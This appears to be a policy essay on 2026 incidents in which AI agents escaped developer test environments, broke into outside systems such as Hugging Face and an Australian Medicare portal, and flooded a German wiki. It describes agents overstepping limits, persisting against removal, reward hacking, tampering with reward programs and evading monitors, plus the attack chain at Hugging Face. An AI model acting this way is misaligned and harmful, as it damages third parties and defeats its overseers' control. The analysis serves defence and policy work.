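The lack of a central switch hinders a government trying to contain an agent more than it hinders an agent trying to do harm. Suppose an agent can reach the outside world through any of 50 networks, and each has a 98% chance of disconnecting when ordered to. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 36% chance that all 50 will disconnect. If the agent instead attacks 50 networks and has a 10% chance of getting into each, it will get into five on average. Five might be enough for a serious attack, whereas a shutdown that leaves one network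 connected may fail completely.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent in one known building. A data centre has a limited number of connections, and its operator knows where they are. Cutting them is far easier than shutting down the internet and affects far fewer people. So finding agents while they are still in one place would be more useful than gaining legal power over every network.

A government could try to make a wider shutdown possible by requiring all networks to obey one emergency control system. But this would create the central switch that Misra says attackers now lack. A capable swarm might take control of the switch, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the company's own computers, and use it to cut off the hospitals and power companies it was meant to protect.

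## The argument that barriers miss the underlying problem

Some critics have a more basic objection to barriers than that they leak or cost too much. They think barriers deal with the wrong problem. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The incidents of 2026 began inside AI developers' own systems.
2. The agents got into other people's systems through weaknesses that human attackers already use.
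3. Barriers restrain mainly those who comply with them.
4. The costs of barriers fall on everyone who uses the internet.
5. So society should put its effort into the cause of the incidents instead.

Each of the first four claims is partly true. The conclusion has its own problem, because the critics disagree about the cause.

### Where the incidents began

Most of the incidents that started the debate fit the first premise. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release tests. Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). The premise needs a small correction for Anthropic, because the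 models it supplied reached the internet through an outside firm's test environment (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

A larger problem is that the known incidents probably overstate the developers' share, because a developer can search its own records, but nobody has a similar collection for agents that criminals run. Anthropic found its first three incidents by going through more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

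The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that in October Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher at the company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn, a free AI platform popular with hackers, that people were using for crime. The users had accidentally left them exposed, so he could watch what they did. One Chinese-speaking hacker gave a group of agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and directed them to attack online shops in four countries. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The attacks did not involve a developer's test environment. Fagerland's search would not have found hackers who hid their copies properly.

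### Old methods at a new price

The agents in the developers' tests mostly used stolen logins and exposed access keys, as human hackers have for decades. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, investigated some of the cases with the research group Transluce. He told Sabin that the hacks were "quite rudimentary" and that AI models largely exploit weaknesses that defenders already know how to prevent.

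The July breach doesn't fit this premise well. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face with a method nobody had seen before, and Anthropic notes that they also escaped OpenAI's sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Cable could answer that a new flaw in one program is often a familiar kind of mistake, but its owner can't install a fix until somebody finds the flaw.

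Even an old method becomes more dangerous when it becomes cheap. Fagerland estimated that the hacker's campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, or $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Paying a person $40 an hour for that time would cost $920, without counting failed attempts. At $50, an attacker can afford to target small businesses that weren't worth a week of a skilled person's time.

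Some of the harm involved no security weakness. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. The agents used a function open to any visitor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that one agent sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a murder.

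Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. They are still a problem for the critics' argument. Repairing software would not have protected the wiki, because a wiki has to let strangers edit. A barrier, such as a limit on how often each visitor could edit, might have protected it.

### Which barriers need cooperation

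The third premise holds for robots.txt and signed requests, which an agent's operator can ignore. But a barrier can need the developer's cooperation without needing the agent's. For example, OpenAI has to choose to train an agent offline, but once it does, a machine with no route to the internet confines the agent even if it would disobey an instruction to stay off the internet.

A well-defended website doesn't need anyone else's cooperation to keep agents out. The Chinese-speaking hacker ignored the site owners' wishes, yet the agents got into only about one in twelve of the sites they attacked. Some attempts may still have been under way when Fagerland counted, so the figure is a rough guide to how well the sites' defences worked.

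The premise is strongest against rules for particular developers. The hacker appeared to be using both Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anthropic can close an account if it notices the abuse, but DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a hacker can use them without an account.

### Who pays for a less open internet

Sally Wentworth, head of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, defended openness in Arab News in September as the UN General Assembly met. Her main example is the World Wide Web. It began as a tool for scientists and spread around the world after the European physics laboratory CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993, letting anyone use and change it. She thinks AI owes much to the same tradition of openness. She warns that closed platforms and national networks are turning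 the internet into "a patchwork of confined spaces", and that government shutdowns can cut people off from economic and civic life for days.

Wentworth's warning applies to some barriers against agents, although she wasn't writing about them. It applies especially to credentials that only a few large companies can issue and to government powers over networks. It hardly applies to offline training, because nobody who reads a public web page loses anything when OpenAI trains a model on a saved copy of it.

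Doing without barriers also causes problems, and not only for the developers. Volunteers, for example, had to clean up the German wiki. The fourth premise is therefore a good reason to compare each barrier's drawbacks with the harm it prevents, but it gives little reason to reject all barriers.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that barriers can't replace work on the cause. It could still be right to have both, just as a family with faulty wiring should repair it and keep the smoke alarm. The critics also assume there is one cause when they advise concentrating on it, but they have offered at least three.

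### Negligence

In an Associated Press article republished by Business Standard, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade called the breach of Hugging Face an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He is a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said in the same article that "no security engineer would ever let that system run".

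More evidence for this view emerged a week later. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees. Months before the breach, they wrote to executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response. They spoke anonymously, but the Times saw the messages. This is more damaging than OpenAI's own account of May and June, in which staff noticed warning signs and misjudged them, because here people with the power to slow the tests were warned and chose not to slow them.

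In an essay quoted by Tom's Guide, Dario Amodei wrote that it "would be a mistake" to treat the breach as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Hugging Face's chief executive also called the breach a problem for the whole industry. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, points out that the case for a large industry-wide response is less clear if the cause was a badly configured test environment, as some security researchers believe.

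Both executives stand to gain something from the wider view. It makes Anthropic's incidents look less like Anthropic's fault, and Hugging Face's chief was asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for security research. Amodei's facts are right, but they don't refute the charge of negligence, since several companies can be careless at once, especially when they are racing one another. Anthropic blamed its July incidents partly on "a failure of operational security". It had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly, with no second defence if it wasn't.

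Negligence explains how the agents got out and why they stayed out for so long, but not why they tried to get out.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

The argument about negligence is partly about the word "rogue". The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) says that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its task. The journalist Higgins, in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), thinks the word also implies that the agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and that it excuses companies like OpenAI from blame.

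Higgins was responding to news that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian and American government databases after failing at routine research tasks. He argues that nobody had forbidden the agents to hack, and that OpenAI could have solved the problem by forbidding it. His main evidence is a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' "use of internet access during training and evaluation". That statement doesn't describe the agents' instructions, so it can't show that they had no restrictions.

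His description fits some incidents at Anthropic. The testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but didn't tell it to stay offline. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. But his description doesn't fit the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents involved offline, and many of them recorded that the attack was outside their task.

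Whether the agents disobeyed may matter less for blame than either side suggests. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog was ignoring a command. Komaitis and Chowdhury similarly distinguish an agent's ability to operate by itself from moral or legal responsibility, which stays with the people and organisations that set its goals and grant its permissions. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lawsuit over the July breach also claims OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". That claim could be right even if every agent had disobeyed a clear instruction, though OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

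Higgins is therefore right that talk of rogue agents can distract people from the company. But he also says that AI can't take independent actions, which overlooks cases like one that Cable's team found. An agent assigned to look up Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s met obstacles and started testing the site for security flaws without being asked. A developer who expects agents to do only what people ask would not think to watch for this.

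### An internet that machines can read

Komaitis emphasizes what happened after OpenAI's agents got out. He calls the internet "legible" to machines. The internet's name directory shows where systems are, public documentation explains how they work, and shared code reveals which components a program depends on. This information lets a small company connect its website to a payment service without negotiating the technical details, but it also shows an agent possible ways into those systems.

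Komaitis compares the breach with two earlier emergencies. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update to network management software, and thousands of organisations installed it because they trusted the supplier. Log4Shell, discovered in 2021, was a flaw in a free component that millions of systems used to keep logs. In both cases, the damage spread through the connections that make the internet useful. He thinks that AI speeds up this kind of attack without changing how it works, and that the internet "functioned exactly as it was designed to function" in July. He fears that restricting agents' access would break up a network whose value lies in its connections.

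Komaitis published this the day after OpenAI admitted the agents were its own, about a month before the company revealed the warnings it had missed since May. He considered the agents' escape less remarkable than what they did afterwards. Given the evidence that has since emerged, the escape deserves at least as much attention as their later actions.

His diagnosis also combines public information with security weaknesses, though the two call for different treatment. Public documentation helps agents, but removing it would hurt many honest programmers. A forgotten server with a leaked password helps hardly anyone except intruders. Most of the measures in Sabin's article deal with such weaknesses. Owners can close exposed services, replace leaked credentials, repair known flaws and limit who has access to what.

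If defenders have known about these weaknesses for decades, though, they have also failed to fix them in that time. Schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to update their software and build defences, according to Business Standard, while the hacker Fagerland watched got into more than 100 companies' websites in about three weeks. Better security also doesn't remove an agent's motive, so an agent would still spend time looking for a flaw in the archive of divorce records even if it couldn't find one.

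### Rewards for getting round obstacles

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says developers have to design the training tasks carefully, because a model may otherwise learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose a developer is training an agent to find train fares, and the grading program checks only whether the agent gives the right price. In one exercise, the railway's fares page requires a staff login. An honest agent looks for the price on other public pages and finds it 30% of the time. A less scrupulous agent guesses the staff password, which works 95% of the time. The program can't detect how an agent got the price, so it gives both agents the same reward for a correct answer.

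At first, the agent guesses the password in 100 of 1,000 attempts and is rewarded for 95 of them. Its 900 honest attempts earn 270 rewards, so password guessing makes up 10% of the attempts but 26% of the successes. If training makes the agent's next attempts resemble its successes, it will guess the password 26% of the time in the second round, 53% in the third and 78% in the fourth. Real training is more complicated, but it pushes in the same direction. This effect is strongest if the price isn't on any public page, because then only password guesses earn rewards and an agent that honestly reports failure gets nothing.

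The developer never asked for an agent that guesses passwords and may not notice that it has made one. The important question is whether such an agent has learned a trick for one exercise or a general habit of getting around obstacles.

Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 of its real training exercises in which models had cheated or could have. It then put the model in simulated situations, some of which resembled the July breach. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It also tampered with the program that calculated its reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

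The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes this good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour in real incidents it caused. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, deliberately concentrated the flawed exercises, and used another AI model to simulate the results of every action. Misra has suggested that OpenAI's agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. That is plausible, since agents that read one another's notes could solve more tasks, but no independent investigator has examined OpenAI's training.

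Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause, even of its own incidents. It also blames "motivated reasoning". Testers had told its models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have interpreted later evidence of the real internet so they could keep believing this. Anthropic also cites recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

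Anthropic's account of its own training blurs the line between bad training and negligence. By spring 2026 the company was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use for longer. A security engineer might reasonably call some of this carelessness too. But the effects of flawed training stay in the model wherever it is used, unlike those of a bad network setting.

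The critics' diagnoses are therefore compatible. In the case of the divorce records, training may explain why the agent went looking for a flaw, and a badly secured archive could have let it in. A careful developer would have told it to stop at the first obstacle and checked that it did. The critics disagree about whose work matters most. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while securing online services falls to millions of owners.

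### A record of who authorised what

Some of the critics also want to add something to the internet. Komaitis wrote in July that the challenge was to make the internet more trustworthy, not less open. In September, he and the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury wrote that this might involve an "authority layer", a common way to record who gave an agent permission to do what, and to check or withdraw that permission.

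Suppose a customer named Anna asks her agent to buy a ticket to Leeds. An ordinary credential would show only that the agent was hers, while the record could also limit the agent to buying one ticket, for no more than £60, before six o'clock. The railway could then refuse a purchase at £90. If the agent bought an £80 ticket from a railway that hadn't checked the record, Anna could use it to show that the agent had no authority to do so.

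Parts of such a layer already exist. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, includes authorisation rules. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find one another and work together, and the IETF has received proposals for tracing permissions through a chain of agents. Komaitis and Chowdhury fear that these projects will connect agents without a shared understanding of who is responsible for them. They consider the technical standards difficult but achievable, and find it harder to say who should divide responsibility along the chain and what choice ordinary people will have when powerful companies negotiate the terms.

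If websites turn away agents without a valid record, the authority layer is a barrier too and faces the same objection as the others. The hacker with 1,200 targets would not have bothered with a record, and OpenAI's agents used credentials that belonged to strangers. The layer would be more useful for settling disputes among people who mean well. Komaitis and Chowdhury can still defend it consistently, because it is meant to help agents act openly for people, while cutting agents off prevents them from acting at all.

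### What barriers can do while the causes remain

Defenders of barriers can accept much of the critics' case and reply that the causes will take time to fix. Anthropic concedes that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions". But *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since ended live web access for its internal evaluations. According to UA.News, the restriction will last until Anthropic is confident it can control and track its agents. The company also says its training in good behaviour is still insufficient when models search the web or operate a computer.

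Anthropic's decision to cut its agents off from the internet strongly supports at least temporary barriers. Anthropic knows its training methods better than any outsider, and working offline makes its tests less realistic, so it would have had reason to avoid the restriction if training were enough. But it acted after its models had misused government websites and after it had briefed the White House. A company in that position might cut its agents off to reassure the government, even if it trusted its training more than it admits.

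Another reply is that some agents will have no responsible developer to correct them. A criminal who downloads an open model, whose files are public, won't retrain it to be more honest. Self-sovereign agents, which would pay for their own computers, might have no operator. These agents are still only a prospect. The Korea Times cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could let AI escape human control.

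This reply works against critics who would rely on better-run AI companies or better training, but not against those who want online services to be more secure, because a repaired server resists a criminal's agent as well as OpenAI's. It also doesn't support a rule that keeps only the leading companies' agents offline.

Such a rule may not give society much time either. In July, Perrigo reported a common view that open models were three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability by about January 2027. A hospital that needs years to update its software will not have finished by then. Developers could make better use of the time. Anthropic, for example, overhauled its system for training exercises in roughly a month, though some flawed exercises still got through.

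Barriers can also make the underlying problem worse if developers use them carelessly during training. Suppose the agent that looks up train fares loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it guessing a password. Guesses the monitor misses still earn the full reward, so the agent may learn to guess in ways the monitor can't detect. When Anthropic added a detector to its riskier training exercises, it modified the detector to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

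## Securing the services that agents can reach

A service can stay open to every visitor and still be hard to misuse. Hugging Face had to work out how to do this in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Most of its repairs work against any intruder, human or agent.

### What Hugging Face changed

The agents got into Hugging Face through the software that processes the datasets users upload. The company fixed the two flaws the agents had exploited. Most of its other repairs limit what a future intruder could do after getting in.

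One repair stops programs from reading the credentials of the machines they run on. A machine rented from a cloud company can get credentials from a service on the cloud's internal network, and at Hugging Face any program on the machine could get them too. The agents took over a program with modest rights and used it to obtain the machine's credentials, which gave them much greater rights. Hugging Face has since blocked this simply by changing settings, so an intruder in the same program would have only that program's rights. In *Every credential was a read* (2026), Delinea, which sells credential management, considers this the most effective single place to break the chain of attack.

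Hugging Face also replaced all the tokens, passwords and keys that its infrastructure used, even on clusters of machines that the agents never entered. Removing an intruder doesn't disable the credentials it stole, and Hugging Face couldn't easily tell which ones the agents had copied, because they had disguised the data they took. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT firm noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The agents had also taken a signing key that let them create valid new tokens, so replacing the old tokens but not the key would have achieved little.

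Finally, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, and wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. On eleven machines, the agents had installed programs that restarted themselves when stopped. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy removes all such programs, including any that an engineer searching for them might miss.

Some limits in place before the attack help explain why the damage wasn't worse. Delinea lists several from Hugging Face's report. The compromised machines had no permission to change anything through the cloud company's controls, so every such attempt failed. Other permission limits blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys. The main production database accepted connections only from listed addresses, so the agents never reached it.

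None of these limits depended on anyone noticing the attack. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack and correctly linked the signs of it, but didn't rate the alert as critical or call the staff on duty. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Serious alerts now reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### Four ordinary precautions

In a passage that skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reprints, Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that AI doesn't change the remedy.

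Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions it needs. Hugging Face broke this rule with an internal tool that used one credential for several clusters and had full control of each. The agents found that credential in a store of 136 keys that a single request could open, and within one second of having it, they controlled two clusters. If Hugging Face had divided the keys evenly among 17 stores, each with its own permission, one request would have revealed eight.

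The rule also applies to a company's own agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe, describes a bug that made Microsoft's workplace assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite customers' rules against this. An assistant without access to those emails could not have summarised them.

Short-lived credentials expire soon after a system issues them, which makes old leaks much less useful. Some cloud credentials can expire after 15 minutes, so anyone who later finds one in an old file can't use it. OpenAI's agents found working logins for four accounts at four outside services exposed in public. In January 2026, a badly configured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million tokens. Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who is still inside and can collect a new one whenever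 the old one expires. For that case, Hugging Face has promised tools that flag a token when someone uses it from an unexpected place. The agents had used credentials belonging to some of Hugging Face's machines from two outside hosting companies.

Separation means keeping systems apart, so that entering one doesn't open the next. It helps far more when defenders watch for failed attempts and remove the intruder. Suppose an agent has to enter four systems in a row, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If it keeps the access it has gained whenever an attempt fails, it needs 20 attempts per system on average, or 80 altogether. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs about 168,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, but they could keep the access they had gained.

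Patching can repair a flaw only after somebody has found it, and even then it may not help for long. After OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, the agents found another route within days. The service ran on Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. In a later update, JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, as Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

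Once a repair is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't yet installed it. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a faulty product, and every 30 days half of those still exposed install the repair. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, 500 organisations will still be exposed. If an agent helps the attacker do it in a day, about 977 will be. The same rate of patching then protects only about 23 organisations in time, instead of 500.

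### What companies told the US standards agency

The industry broadly agrees on most of these precautions. In March 2026, before the breach, NIST received more than 80 substantial comments on how to secure AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises them. Commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring of agents while they run. Most wanted NIST to add guidance on agents to its existing security standards instead of creating a separate system.

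Several commenters, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that at least one control must be outside the AI model and follow fixed rules, because a model may obey commands hidden in what it reads. Some comments cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. For example, a rule in the payment system that rejects transfers above £500 works regardless of what the model has read.

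This agreement is useful evidence because it wasn't a reaction to the July incidents. But it also suits the commercial interests of many commenters, who sell identity systems, monitoring or isolated computing. Trade associations wanted the guidance to be voluntary, and one representing app developers warned that rules written for the largest companies would shut out small ones. The comments mostly concern organisations that use agents themselves, whereas a council or a shop has to deal with agents it didn't choose and may not recognise.

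### Know Your Agent

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, proposes two safeguards for that situation. Its author, Tom Loosemore, is a partner at the consultancy Public Digital. First, when an agent presents signed evidence of who runs it and what its user has allowed, the service would check that evidence and keep a record. Second, for actions with serious consequences, the service would also cap spending, check with the user again, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result.

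Suppose Maria asks an agent to claim a heating benefit of £50 a month. While looking for the form, the agent reads a web page with a hidden command to have the money paid into a criminal's bank account. The benefits office could deal with the request like this:

1. It checks who sent the request. The signature is valid, because the agent really does belong to the company Maria uses.
2. It checks what Maria allowed. Her permission covers a claim paid into her existing account, so the office refuses to use the new one.
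3. It applies its own limits. If Maria had carelessly let the agent manage everything, the second check would have passed, but the office treats a new bank account as unusual and asks her directly. She says no.
4. It sends her a receipt that shows what the agent claimed and which account the office will pay.
5. It gives her a way to undo the request. If she had approved the new account by mistake, the receipt could alert her, and she could cancel before the first payment.

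If the agent works inside Maria's own browser, the office sees an ordinary logged-in customer and has no signature or permission to check. Loosemore's rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry", but the office can apply it only to agents that use a separate entrance. The office's own limits, the receipt and the chance to undo still protect Maria. Loosemore accepts that services may often be unable to tell that an agent is acting, so these protections, the second half of his proposal, are more dependable than the signature and permission checks.

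How well it works depends on how the office asks for approval and how often. If the office emails Maria a link and her agent can read her email, the agent can approve its own request. A phone call, or a prompt on a device that the agent can't operate, would be safer. The office also has to ask rarely, because people who get such questions every day stop reading them.

Spending caps and receipts work better together. If a hijacked shopping agent can spend at most £100 a day and its owner reads the receipts within two days, she loses about £200. If she finds out from a bank statement after 30 days, she could lose £3,000.

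Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how such limits might fit together, but he doesn't know whether they will suit benefits, health, housing or complaints. A shop can refund a payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. Reversing an action also has to be as quick as taking it. Wikis generally keep old versions of their pages, so a volunteer can easily reverse one bad edit, but the German wiki's volunteers faced more than 15,000.

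Some of the pressure on services comes from use that breaks no rules. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may be genuine and come from a person entitled to make it. Loosemore says his checks won't solve this. A municipality with five times the objections will probably need more staff or a simpler procedure.

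### Checks on agents in India's public systems

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, wants to apply similar ideas to a whole country's digital services. India has built public systems that many organisations can connect to, such as UPI for payments and DigiLocker for official documents. In Mint, Matthan argues that their designers assumed every visitor would be a person or a program written by a person. He doubts that developers can make every agent behave well, and notes that a few hours of further training can remove an open model's safeguards. He therefore wants these systems to admit only agents that identify themselves and whose origin there is reason to trust.

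This part of his proposal is a barrier that depends on signed agent identity, so it has all the problems of deciding whom to trust. The other part limits what an agent may do. UPI Circle already lets a customer allow someone else to make payments within set limits, and the organisation that runs UPI plans to extend this to agents. Those limits would still help if a trusted company's agent obeyed a hidden command.

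Matthan admits that people who don't use agents would notice the change too, because anyone who logs in would have to show that the session is theirs. He thinks they will have to put up with the extra inconvenience. This is a bigger demand from a public system than from a shop, since a person who can't get through has nowhere else to get an official document. It would be fairer to ask for more proof only when someone moves money or changes important details.

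### Monitoring agents, and defending with AI

In a paper published ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach, Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European rules rely too much on checking products before they go on sale. An agent can pass a test and then behave differently when it gets new tools or reads hostile text. They want organisations that use agents to limit what the agents can do, record their actions, monitor them while they run, and be able to suspend them. They also want Europe to invest in AI that detects and contains attacks, because they think human defenders will otherwise be too slow.

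Hugging Face's experience supports part of this. Delinea counted about 17,600 actions, only 271 of which came from the stages in which the agents moved through the company's internal systems. Finding those by hand would have taken far too long, and language models helped the company spot and reconstruct the attack. But an alert failed to reach anyone, and AI couldn't make up for that.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects to fighting AI with AI. It argues that very few attacks happen at "machine speed", and that criminals usually find it cheaper and more effective to buy ready-made hacking services than to build their own tools with AI. This is a good reason for a small organisation to fix its passwords before buying an AI monitoring product. The argument is less reassuring about the future, because one hacker's agents had already broken into more than 100 companies for about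 $50 each.

Cheaper measures can also exploit an agent's persistence. SANS, which trains security staff, recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intruder. An agent that tries every credential it finds is especially likely to be detected this way.

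Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. SC Media's *why human speed defense has failed* recommends this because the bugs that mattered at Hugging Face were in ordinary code that anyone could have checked. Anthropic has given selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries.

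It is still uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, as Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* acknowledges. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Csernatoni and Pawlak, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a well-secured network with active defenders. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may not last, but it suggests that good defences make a real difference against a capable agent.

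### Small organisations and the cost of defence

Few organisations have defences like that. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect hospitals, utilities, local authorities and small operators of critical infrastructure to be the weakest points, because they have fewer technical staff and less spare equipment. They say these organisations need direct support as well as legal duties. A requirement to patch within a day won't help a rural hospital if its only technician is away.

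Some precautions suit small organisations better than others. A supplier could block access to machines' credentials for all its customers by changing a setting. A small charity can move its website to a host that installs security fixes automatically, but the charity then depends on that host, and a flaw at a large host exposes many customers at once. Constant monitoring costs much more, so small organisations would probably have to share it.

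The speed of attacks makes all these precautions more urgent, but it weakens some more than others. Patching and human monitoring are less useful when an attack takes hours instead of weeks, whereas an intruder can't use a permission that a program doesn't have, however fast the attack is. An organisation with few resources should start with least privilege, short-lived credentials, and caps on whatever would do the most harm if misused.

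The remaining objection is that securing every service unfairly moves part of the cost of unsafe agents from a few AI developers to everyone their agents might reach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face had to deal with an emergency that began with OpenAI's test. Hugging Face had good reason to repair its weaknesses anyway, since a criminal could have used them. It had much less reason to bear the cost of the emergency, which included outside investigators, staff working around the clock and new credentials for clusters the agents had never entered.

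## Making developers answerable for their agents

Governments could shift more of the burden of unsafe agents to the companies that build and run them by requiring those companies to report what their agents do, let outsiders inspect their work and pay for any damage. The companies could also change how they train their models, or develop new ones more slowly. An incident in Australia is a good test of what reporting can achieve.

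### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), it found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public page, without an account or password.

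The portal holds only aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in telling his government, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the previous event |
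|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 4 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 5 |

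OpenAI warned Services Australia 83 days after the break-in. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, to 15 August, and a 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by 14 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the break-in or stopped the agent, which had finished in June. The main benefit would have been that Services Australia could close the flaw sooner, before another intruder found it.

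Faster detection would have saved more time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The same speed in June would have saved 81 days. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look for incidents, so the law should also require monitoring.

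Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but its report was still inaccurate. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, whereas Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company later said the model had. Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information early. A reporting law could require a short first notice, followed by corrections.

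Government staff also took almost 36 hours to find the warning, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency then rated the incident low-impact. A designated contact for AI incidents would be a cheap improvement.

Services Australia's record suggests that a deadline needs enforcement. Its staff have 30 days by law to assess a suspected leak of personal data, but an internal audit found that they were missing this limit. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 breaches. OpenAI was quicker, taking 29 days from recording the break-in to sending the email.

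### Reporting laws and what they leave out

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. The main legal duties come from a few states and the European Union.

| Rule | Time allowed | Would it cover a case like the Medicare portal? |
|---|---|---|
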